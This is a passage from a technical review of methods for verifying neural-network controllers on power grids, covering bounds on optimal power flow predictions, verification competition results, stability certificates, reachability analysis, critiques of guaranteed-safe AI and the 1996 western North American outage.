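Giraud and colleagues worked with the full equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses and included the worst-case bound in training. They compared two designs. A "power network" predicts each generator's output and voltage, and a conventional solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. The solver repeats its calculation until the numbers settle, so a verifier has no fixed formula through which to carry its bounds and can verify only the generators' power and voltage settings. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus. Currents and power flows then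 follow from fixed formulas, so a verifier can bound them all.

Ordinary training penalizes the network when it breaks a limit in a training case. Giraud and colleagues added a second penalty, based on the worst violation that CROWN's bounds allow anywhere in the demand range. They applied it to voltages and currents before power, because power is the product of the two and its bounds depend on how tightly both are bounded. Suppose a current lies between 0 and 2 pu. At a voltage and current of 1 pu, the linear bounds on the product are 0.95 and 1.05 if the voltage can range from 0.95 to 1.05 pu, but 0.5 and 1.5 if it can range from 0.5 to 1.5 pu.

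After training, the researchers used the stronger branch-and-bound verifier in a binary search for an upper bound on the worst violation. If the verifier proved that no violation exceeded 1 pu, they tried 0.5 pu. If it then found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried 0.75 pu, and so on. The result is the lowest bound that the verifier proved.

The table shows how far the voltage networks could exceed the voltage limits, in per unit, when each demand is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

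| Grid | Verified bound, ordinary training | Verified bound, new training | Largest in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Largest in 5,000 tests, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Like the 49,900 MW in the small example, 53.0 pu is an upper bound that the verifier could not lower any further; nobody observed a voltage 53 times normal. The new training reduced this bound by a factor of about 150, to 0.35 pu, so engineers can prove a much tighter limit. But the largest violation found in tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The true worst case is therefore between 0.01 and 53.0 pu for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu for the new one. The new network is clearly easier to verify, but it is still unknown whether its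 worst behaviour is any better.

A bound of 0.35 pu is still too large for operation. If the lowest permitted voltage is 0.95 pu, the guarantee would allow a voltage of 0.60 pu, at which motors would stall. Giraud and colleagues say only that the bound might need to come down further before widespread use. They describe their work as the first complete verification of all the operating limits for large networks of this type. "Complete" here means that they calculated a bound for every kind of limit, though most of the bounds still allow violations.

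Some results were much better. On the 57-bus grid, the bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 pu to zero, which proves that the voltage network's predictions never overload a line within the demand range. The power network for the 118-bus grid had a bound of zero on generator voltage violations, and for the 793-bus grid the same bound fell from 2.83 to 0.09 pu.

More computing time might tighten the remaining bounds, since each search had only 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. Bounding the voltage networks is also hard for another reason. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the demand range, the power networks' violations fell almost to zero, but the voltage networks' bounds stayed large even for very small ranges. The researchers attribute these large bounds mainly to the nonlinear formulas that turn predicted voltages into power and current.

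### Predictions that do not match demand

Another problem with the voltage network is that the power its predicted voltages imply at each bus may differ from what customers there are using. A tighter bound would not solve this. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the new penalty matched 98.7% of active power demand over the whole system, but that figure lets surpluses at some buses cancel shortages at others. At individual buses, the average match was only 84.9% for active power and 72.0% for reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage and does no useful work. Ordinary training did better, at 89.5% and 81.7%.

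A real grid can't settle into a state where supply and demand differ at a bus. If an operator applied the neural network's generator settings, the actual voltages and flows would differ from the predicted ones, and the bound covers only the predictions. The same limit applies even to the proof of no overloads on the 57-bus grid, although the match there was much closer, at 98.4% and 96.5%.

Small errors in voltage can also cause large errors in current. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with very low impedance, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu produces a current error of about 50 pu.

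The power network avoids the mismatch because a conventional solver balances every bus, but its bounds cover only the generator settings. An engineer therefore has to choose between guarantees on every limit in a slightly wrong predicted state and guarantees on a few settings in a physically consistent one. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for bounds on the solver's result, which would remove the need to choose.

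The new penalty also increased the training time of the 793-bus voltage network from 20 hours to 28. Once trained, the network calculates a full grid state about 60,000 times as fast as the conventional optimisation, and the cost of its solution is within about 1% of the conventional one.

### What the verification competitions show

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers give each tool a neural network, a specification and a time limit, and the tool has to prove that the network meets the specification or find a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none if it gives no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

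Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The verifier, which Giraud and colleagues also used, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch-and-bound. It also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, compared with 13 in 2026. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so AI is already making verifiers much easier to write.

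One set of 69 problems comes from power grids. In these problems, a network predicts the solution of an optimal power flow problem, and extra layers calculate how much that solution violates the limits on voltage, line flow, generation or power balance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 66, and the next best tool solved 48.

This looks far better than the results of Giraud and colleagues, but the question is easier. Each problem covers only changes around a single demand profile that has a known solution. The researchers who set the problems also adjusted the size of these changes and the permitted violation according to how easily a simple attack could find a failure. A proof in the competition may therefore allow a larger violation than an operator would accept.

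Local proofs could still be useful. The time limit for these problems averaged 10 minutes, so an operator might verify a network for demand near the forecast for the next few hours before using the network. A monitor like the one in the battery example could switch to the conventional calculation if demand left the verified range.

The range of inputs a proof must cover often matters more than the size of the network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), but only 123 of 200 for image networks with around 70,000. In some of the problems for the larger network, only one pixel changes, which leaves most neurons clearly on or off. The smaller networks also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

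| Networks | Inputs | Size | Range covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, 118 buses | 99 | 150 neurons | Demand from 60% to 100% of maximum | Worst case, assuming that fixed neurons never switch |
| Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 200 buses | 399 | 100 neurons | Demand within 50% of nominal | Upper bound on prediction error |
| Giraud and colleagues, 793 buses | 1,006 | 750 neurons | Demand from 60% to 100% of nominal | Upper bounds, too loose for operation |
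| Competition, optimal power flow | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | Changes around one demand profile | 68 of 69 solved |
| Competition, certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 solved |

The last row shows that verifiers can cover a whole domain when it has only a few dimensions. This may be possible for a controller for one battery or one transformer, but a network that reads a thousand measurements is much harder to verify.

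The grid networks in the table predict continuous quantities, whereas a controller that switches lines chooses one action from a list. The ACAS Xu networks, another set of competition problems, also choose from a list. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and picks one of five turn instructions to keep an aircraft from colliding with another. The first verifiers took from seconds to days on these problems and never finished some. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. A controller for a large grid may have to choose among tens of thousands of actions, and the verifier would have to show that no unsafe action ever gets the best score.

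All of these proofs also concern a single decision. Showing that a grid stays stable over many decisions requires further methods.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 such answers, and its developer blames part of its poor result on a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, gave none.

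These counts combine two kinds of error, invalid counterexamples and false proofs. Engineers can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on that input, so it wastes only some of their time. A false proof is more dangerous because it could lead to an unsafe controller going into service without anybody noticing.

Rounding makes some verification results ambiguous. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the 0.501 in the small example becomes about 0.50099999, which lowers the peak error from 50 MW to about 49.9994 MW. If the limit were 49.9997 MW, the network would violate its specification in exact arithmetic but meet it in 32-bit arithmetic. A difference of less than a kilowatt doesn't matter to a grid, but a large network rounds at every step, and different processors may add the same numbers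 in a different order.

Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 19.9 MW when the real limit is 20 MW, provided they know how large the errors can be. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which are faster. Giraud and colleagues trained on ordinary processors for their two largest grids, partly because their method needed higher precision.

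The organisers also had to change their rules because of rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and a standard program calculates the network's output. If that output breaks the limit only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. In the small example, that tolerance would be 0.1 MW.

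False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers generally mark a reported proof wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on the image networks with around 70,000 parameters, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have been better at these problems, but the researchers who set them had removed most cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a network as safe when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound, yet the tool received credit for 204 such answers.

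Some test problems address this weakness. One set contains hidden counterexamples that are hard for standard searches to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer on this set, and NeuralSAT gave eight. Another set consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into neural networks.

An operator could run two verifiers and accept a proof only if both agree. That would catch many bugs, but it could miss errors in code the verifiers share. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, use the same library for their linear bounds.

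A better safeguard would be a proof that a small, separate program can check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. For the network with the 50 MW spike, the proof would need only two branches and a few straight lines. A proof for a large neural network built for a grid could have a vast number of branches, and the checker would have to allow for rounding in each one.

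## Whether a guarantee can cover behaviour over time

A controller can give an acceptable order every time and still make the grid unstable. Suppose a learned controller reads the voltage error at a bus once a minute and orders a correction, but each correction is 2.1 times as large as it should be. An error of +0.010 pu becomes −0.011 pu, then +0.0121 pu, and its size keeps growing by 10% a minute. After 17 minutes, the voltage is more than 0.05 pu from normal. Every order up to then is in the right direction and no larger than 0.1 pu, so a verifier that checks single outputs for those two properties would pass the controller.

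In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear controller to imitate near-optimal frequency support from a wind turbine. After a sudden disturbance, the controller kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge. When they added a stability condition to the training, the frequency settled.

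*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that the closed loop is also harder to verify than the network alone, because each output changes the grid and therefore the network's next input. Engineers can either find a quantity that must keep falling until the grid is back to normal, or calculate a region that contains every state the grid could reach.

### A quantity that can only fall

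A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. A Lyapunov function works like that energy. It is zero when the system is in its normal state, and in every other state it is positive and decreases over time. If engineers can find such a function, they don't need to simulate every path the system might take to know that it will return to normal.

The simplest model of grid frequency treats all the generators in an area as one rotating mass:

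M · dω/dt = p − D·ω + u(ω).

Here ω is the deviation from normal frequency in hertz, p is the disturbance in megawatts (positive for surplus generation), and u is the power that the controller adds. M is the inertia, and D is the damping, which measures how strongly the grid resists a deviation by itself. The Lyapunov function is V = ½Mω², and its rate of change is

dV/dt = p·ω − D·ω² + ω·u(ω).

When p is zero, the first term disappears. The second is negative unless the frequency is normal. The third is never positive if the control always opposes the deviation, adding power when the frequency is low and removing it when the frequency is high. V therefore falls until the frequency is back to normal, regardless of the network's size or what else training did to the shape of u.

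With a lasting disturbance, the frequency may not return to normal, but engineers can still limit how far it moves. Suppose the damping D is 1,000 MW/Hz, the disturbance is at most 500 MW in either direction, and the control supplies at least 1,500 MW per hertz of deviation. At +0.2 Hz, damping offsets 200 MW and the control at least 300 MW, which is enough to cancel the largest disturbance, so the frequency cannot rise further. The same argument applies at −0.2 Hz. A deviation that starts within 0.2 Hz therefore stays there, however the disturbance varies within its limit.

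Real equipment has a maximum output. If the control saturates at 200 MW, 100 MW of the disturbance is still not offset at 0.2 Hz, and the deviation can keep growing until it reaches 0.3 Hz, where damping offsets 300 MW and the control offsets 200 MW. The bound therefore becomes 0.3 Hz. With no control, it would be 0.5 Hz.

### What delay does

This proof assumes that the control responds to the present frequency. If its measurement is a second old, it might show a deviation of 0.15 Hz when the actual deviation has reached 0.2 Hz. A control with a slope of exactly 1,500 MW/Hz would then supply 225 MW instead of 300 MW, and the deviation would keep growing past the supposed limit.

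A long enough delay can also make the loop unstable, as in the earlier example of a controller damping a power swing. If the control has a constant slope K greater than D, the loop is stable only when the delay is shorter than

M × arccos(−D/K) / √(K² − D²).

With M at 5,000 megawatt-seconds per hertz, a slope of 1,500 MW/Hz tolerates a delay of about 10 seconds, but a slope of 15,000 MW/Hz tolerates only 0.55 seconds. A real grid would tolerate less, because this model leaves out the response time of governors and turbines. Engineers therefore have to limit the slope of the control as well as its direction when there is a delay, whereas without one a steeper control only tightens the frequency bound.

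Controllers that act in steps have a similar limit. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, study networks that set the reactive power of solar inverters and batteries to regulate voltage. At each step, the equipment moves a fraction ε of the way from its present output to the network's target. The proof of stability requires ε to be below 1 and also below

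2 / (1 + L²X²),

where L is the steepest response of the controllers and X measures how strongly reactive power changes the voltage. If L × X is 3, each step may cover less than a fifth of the distance. This is a cautious limit. For a single bus with a straight-line control, any step below a half would be stable.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

The frequency proof needs only a control that opposes the deviation, so engineers can design a network that always does this. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) restricts the weights so that the output is zero at normal frequency and changes in only one direction as the deviation grows. Training can then choose any curve that meets those conditions. The paper reports that reinforcement learning without the restriction could produce unstable controllers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal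 Frequency Control* (2022) extends the idea to controllers that return the frequency fully to normal after a lasting disturbance.

A more recent version, *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026), also shares the work among generators at the lowest cost. In simulations of a standard 39-bus grid, the frequency dipped less and recovered faster, and the control effort cost less. With designs like these, nobody has to run a verifier after training or retraining, because every network that training can produce meets the stability condition.

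The restriction can cost performance. Earlier voltage controllers of this type each had to use only the voltage at their own bus. Yuan and colleagues prove that the controllers need to satisfy the condition only as a group. For any two sets of voltages v and v′, they require that

the sum over all buses of (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′)) × (vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0,

where φᵢ is the reactive power that controller i aims for. An inverter can therefore respond to its neighbours' voltages if the group as a whole still pushes against voltage changes. This works with whatever communication links the grid has, including none.

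Yuan and colleagues proved stability from any starting point, but only for a linear approximation of the power flow equations. For the exact equations, their proof covers only starting points close enough to the final state, and they left calculating how close to future work. They tested performance in simulations of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, using campus data.

Some controllers need several measurements, so a curve in one variable is not enough. The neural controller of Kamal and colleagues reads four quantities in a small grid of diesel generators and wind turbines: generator speed, engine power, the governor's valve position and the turbine's rotor speed. The Lyapunov function is a weighted sum of the squares and products of these quantities' deviations from normal. To avoid analysing every neuron exactly, the researchers assume only that each neuron's output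 lies between two straight lines through zero. They then require the function to fall for every output in that range. This turns stability into a matrix condition that standard software can solve, and training alternates between imitating good control and satisfying the condition.

Their certificate proves only that a linear model with four variables returns to normal after a disturbance has ended, which is less than "performance-guaranteed" in the title suggests. It does not prove that the frequency stays above the safety limit of 59.5 Hz, and in some runs of that model the frequency fell slightly below its limit. Training also stops once the network and the certificate agree to within a tolerance, so an engineer should recheck the finished weights.

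The evidence for the 59.5 Hz limit comes from detailed simulations of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a disturbance of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. Kamal and colleagues tested two smaller disturbances with similar results. They also had to force small outputs to zero, because the trained network kept producing small power commands under normal conditions.

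All these methods need a model of the grid. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) instead learns a stability condition from data. If the learned condition holds in every state, it yields a Lyapunov function and the control is stable. But the training only penalises violations, so it does not rule them out.

### Training a network to be the certificate

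Engineers often have no simple formula for V when a real grid undergoes a large disturbance. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, explain that the traditional energy functions usually require assumptions such as negligible line losses, and tend to class many stable states as doubtful. Researchers can instead train a neural network to serve as V, even if the controller is entirely conventional.

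Training makes V fall at the sampled states, but V may still rise between them. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) therefore checks its trained functions with an SMT solver, a program that looks for a state that breaks the condition or proves none exists. These solvers become very slow as the number of variables grows.

*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (Liu, Zheng and Lu, 2026) checks a mesh of points instead of using a solver. Each check also covers the states around its point, because there is a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to another. The voltage test covered nearby demands in the same way. V must fall fast enough at every mesh point that it cannot rise at the states in between.

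They applied this to railway power supplies in which three to five substations feed the same overhead line. The substations have to get back into step with one another, which is the same problem a grid has after a short circuit. The table gives each method's computing time and the share of the studied region from which the method found the system would recover.

| Method | 3 substations | 4 substations | 5 substations |
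|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with mesh check (Liu and colleagues) | 22 s, 51% | 295 s, 53% | 2,361 s, 63% |
| Neural network with SMT solver | 72 s, 41% | 3,664 s, 46% | Failed after 13.5 hours |
| Sum of squares | 4 s, 22% | 52 s, 30% | 1,201 s, 48% |
| Linear matrix inequality | 130 s, 22% | 6,651 s, 24% | 10,928 s, 2% |

The sum-of-squares method was faster, but it replaces the sine functions in the equations with polynomials, so its certificates apply only to the approximation.

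The mesh check also has gaps, which make it closer to a very dense set of tests with a safety margin than to a proof. Liu and colleagues use the equations at a single point, the normal operating state, to estimate how fast the system's behaviour can change, but it could change faster elsewhere. They take the steepest slope of V from the mesh points, although V could be steeper between them. Their formula also uses the slope of V where a strict bound would require the rate at which that slope changes. Near the normal state, V hardly changes, so mesh points there cannot pass the test and that region needs a separate argument. In six hardware-in-the-loop tests with simulated short circuits, the system recovered each time, as the method had predicted.

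A mesh also becomes impractical for large systems, since 20 points for each of 20 variables would already make about 10²⁶.

Han and colleagues replace a single large function with small networks, one for each type of component, such as a kind of bus or line, and combine their outputs. The same small networks work for every grid made of those components, whereas an ordinary neural Lyapunov function becomes invalid when the grid's layout changes. This would be valuable to operators who switch lines every day. The training scheme allows checks by solver, by sampling or by both, but a function checked only by sampling has the same limits as any other tested system.

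### Enclosing everything the grid could do

A reachable set contains every state the grid could be in at a given time, from any starting state and under any disturbance in the operating domain. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the grid is safe for the period they cover. The calculation can also run backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to one, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains.

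Computers can seldom calculate these sets exactly, so they calculate larger sets that are certain to contain them. The excess can grow quickly, particularly if the tool uses only a range for the network's output. In the frequency example, a control with a slope of exactly 1,500 MW/Hz gives between −300 and +300 MW while the deviation is within 0.2 Hz. A tool that keeps only this range has to allow for 300 MW in the wrong direction at +0.2 Hz. With one-second steps, its bound grows to 0.32 Hz after the first step and 0.45 Hz after the second, although the real deviation stays within 0.2 Hz. Better tools track how the output depends on the state, as CROWN does with its straight lines.

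Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 closed-loop problems with neural controllers. One tool, CROWN-Reach, combines bounds from the α,β-CROWN verifier with a calculation of how the physical system moves. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car when the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools have to show that the cars stay a safe distance apart for 5 seconds, or 50 control decisions. In another, a network with 500 neurons steers a vehicle for 10 seconds from a starting area only 0.05 units wide in each direction. The physical models in these two problems have six and four variables, far fewer than a model of a transmission grid would have.

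*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a more precise method that finds the worst disturbance in each state. When the controller is a neural network, the method uses a verifier to bound the network's output in that state and assumes the worst output within the bound. It also assumes the worst-case measurement error. If the frequency meter in the example could be wrong by 0.05 Hz, a control with the minimum slope might supply only 225 MW at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, and the guaranteed limit would rise to 0.23 Hz. The paper demonstrates the method on a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

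That method can be too slow for large grids, according to Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026) in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*. They simplify the grid to a linear model and separate its oscillating and non-oscillating motion, because each has its own bound that is quick to compute. On a 39-bus grid with five conventional generators and five inverters, they bounded the grid's possible behaviour over six seconds after two simultaneous load changes of uncertain size. This took 0.096 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for 30 detailed simulations.

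The proof covers the simplified model, and the 30 simulations tested whether that model was good enough. Nearly all the simulated curves stayed inside the calculated limits. The frequency at the one inverter that follows the grid's frequency went outside them for about 0.1 seconds, because the simplified model ignores how that inverter measures frequency. An operator could add a margin for this error, but 30 simulations do not show how large it has to be. The study used only conventional controls. Adding neural networks would also require bounds on their outputs, which would widen the calculated limits.

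### When separate certificates combine

A grid will have many learned controllers, often from different companies that do not share their designs. In the one-area frequency model without delay, their certificates combine automatically, because if every controller opposes the frequency deviation, their total output does too, and V still falls.

This is no longer true with delay. Suppose two companies each run a group of batteries that responds with a slope of 7,500 MW/Hz after a delay of 0.8 seconds. In the example grid, either group would be stable alone, because the longest tolerable delay at that slope is about 1.15 seconds. Together they have a slope of 15,000 MW/Hz, which lowers the longest tolerable delay to 0.55 seconds. Any small disturbance would start an oscillation that grew until the batteries reached their power limits. Both companies could have correct certificates, but each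 would have proved stability only for a grid without the other's batteries.

Engineers can prevent this by giving each controller a share of a common limit, for example by using the *small-gain theorem*. If part A passes on at most 80% of any disturbance from part B, and B passes on at most 90% of any disturbance from A, then at most 72% remains after a full round trip. The disturbance dies out, and neither company has to reveal how its controller works. If the product of the two figures is above 100%, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the grid might still be stable. Such limits are often stricter than necessary, as Han and colleagues note of decentralised conditions in general.

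*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) constrains neural controllers to keep the gain of the whole network within a limit. In one version, each controller needs information only from its neighbours, so when a unit joins or leaves, engineers have to recertify only the area around it. Another version uses information about the whole network and can give the controllers more freedom.

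For conventional controls, *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) divides the inverters into clusters and checks each cluster's voltage stability using that cluster's data and limited information from its neighbours. These certificates cover only small disturbances. *Decentralized and Equilibrium-Set-Oriented Stability Analysis and Control for Power Systems* (2026) derives stability conditions for a mixture of devices and tests them on a 39-bus grid with eight conventional generators and eight inverter-based sources, using simulated disturbances and random operating conditions. Researchers working on reachable sets have also split grids into parts to keep the calculations manageable, according to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026).

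Kamal and colleagues tested two of their neural controllers on the same microgrid, with each controller using only local measurements. Both generators' frequencies stayed within the limit in every simulation. But the stability certificate covers only one generator paired with one wind turbine, so the simulations are the only evidence that the two controllers work safely together.

### RAND's simulations of many operators

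Controllers and operators can also affect one another through their economic decisions. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes the RAND simulations mentioned earlier, in which performance fell as more operators used AI. In the model, some operators decide how much power to generate and others how much demand to serve. Each tries to increase its own payoff, which includes a penalty when total supply and demand differ. A single score adds up the benefits, costs and penalties for the whole grid.

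In the model, "AI" means that an operator can evaluate every possible level of output or demand, while operators without AI consider only levels close to their present one. Both kinds of operator usually choose well but occasionally choose badly at random. The model contains no trained network and does not simulate frequency or voltage.

Tapia and colleagues ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled operators on each side of the market. With one or three on each side, the score rose steadily towards its maximum, which is near zero. With six or more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards about −4.5 million. In the original version of the model, where every operator can consider all options, no run that reached this level recovered.

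The runs fell because an operator with a full range of options can make a very large mistake that others may be unable to correct, either because they can change their own output only a little or because they are on the wrong side of the market. Operators without AI stabilised the grid because their mistakes were small and easy to correct. RAND's public summary puts more weight on the difficulty these operators had in following the AI users' unexpected moves.

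Tapia and colleagues also modelled faster decisions, more reliable communication and a greater tendency to pick the best option, none of which caused a similar fall. They caution that the results come from one algorithm, and that they could not fully reproduce the published model they based theirs on.

When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-enabled operators to options near their present level, the collapse no longer occurred. This restriction is similar to the step limit that Yuan and colleagues need for their voltage controllers, and a safety filter could enforce it without information about how an operator makes decisions. However, the score settled at about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million but much worse than the roughly −15,000 that the model reached with only a few unrestricted AI users. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better,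 but they did not test this.

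## Whether the model and the specification match the real grid

A proof of safety applies only if the grid behaves as the model allows and stays within the operating domain. If an unforeseen event makes one of these conditions false, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. In Dalrymple's example of a transformer that overheats during a cloudy heatwave, the false condition might be the model's assumption that the transformer has the same rating in all weather.

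Simulated tests share this weakness, because a simulator is also a model. If its equations are wrong, a dangerous controller can pass 30,000 simulated years of testing and also be proved safe using the same equations. Live trials and operating records don't depend on a model, but they cover only conditions that have already occurred.

### Critics of provable safety

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied to the main critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann considered two critiques the most substantive. One is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and the other is an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

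Dickson mainly argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. For example, engineers formally verified the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, showing that it was free of errors for every permitted input. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission to software. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

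Many of Dickson's examples come from biology. Proving that a new virus is harmless would seem to require simulating the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds calls the biological models that some proposals need "wildly past the state of the art".

Power grids are a much easier case, since engineers built them and simulate them every day. Ammann accepts that the method suits only fields with a solid scientific basis, and lists electrical grids among the good fits and chatbots among the bad ones. But two of Dickson's other objections apply to grids. One is that a model needs accurate data about the system's current state, which is often hard to get. The other is that a person looking at a machine can't easily tell whether it is the one described in the proof, since its wiring or settings may differ.

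Ammann replies mainly that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers can widen such ranges until they are confident that the truth lies inside. Ammann also relies on the explicit assumptions and the monitor with a backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. In a separate reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that advocates do not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm.

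In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that ranges can be wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds strongly supports monitoring, but points out that nobody who really believed in the guarantee would see any need for it.

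The last remark is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but not of the method. If a certificate holds only while demand is below 12 megawatts, a meter that checks demand makes the certificate more useful. The complaint about feasibility is harder to dismiss. Giraud and colleagues' bound of 53 pu on a voltage was true but useless, even before allowing for errors in the grid model.

### Where verified software still had bugs

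Software gives some idea of how often a proof's assumptions turn out to be false. The random tests of C compilers described earlier found a few bugs in CompCert, all outside the part its developers had proved correct. Two of the bugs produced an instruction containing a number such as −44,432, but the processor reserves only 16 bits for that number, so it cannot accept anything below −32,768. The developers' model of the processor omitted this limit, so their proof applied to a processor slightly different from the real one. They had expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers, and it did, so the bugs caused no harm.

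*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

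The proofs worked, and the remaining bugs were concentrated where the proofs relied on assumptions about the outside world. For a grid controller, the equivalent places to concentrate tests would be the conversion of meter readings into network inputs, the communication links, and the relay settings that engineers copied into the model. The outside world was also fairly simple in these examples, since a disk or a computer network can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than a power grid can.

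### The western North American outage of 1996

On 10 August 1996, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and tripped. About five minutes later, another line sagged into a tree, and 13 generators at a hydroelectric plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power swung between the north and south of the system, in swings that grew for 75 seconds until the lines between Oregon and California opened. The western grid then split into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

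*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes how engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal transmission operator, tried to reproduce the outage in simulation. They began with the model that western utilities used for planning, which combined data from each utility. The simulated grid stayed stable. Its swings died out, and its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real grid's had.

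They needed five changes to match the recordings:

- a detailed model of the direct-current link between Oregon and Los Angeles, whose simulated version had kept its power constant when the real one oscillated
- the automatic signals that told some hydroelectric plants to raise output, which loaded the weakened lines further
- large steam turbines that did not respond to the fall in frequency
- the actual voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia River
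- air conditioners and irrigation pumps, whose motors respond to voltage differently from the loads in the old model.

The table compares the recorded swings with those in the corrected model. Damping measures how quickly the swings die out, and a negative value means they grow. At a damping of −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before.

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected model |
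|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After hydroelectric plants raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Before the grid splits | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

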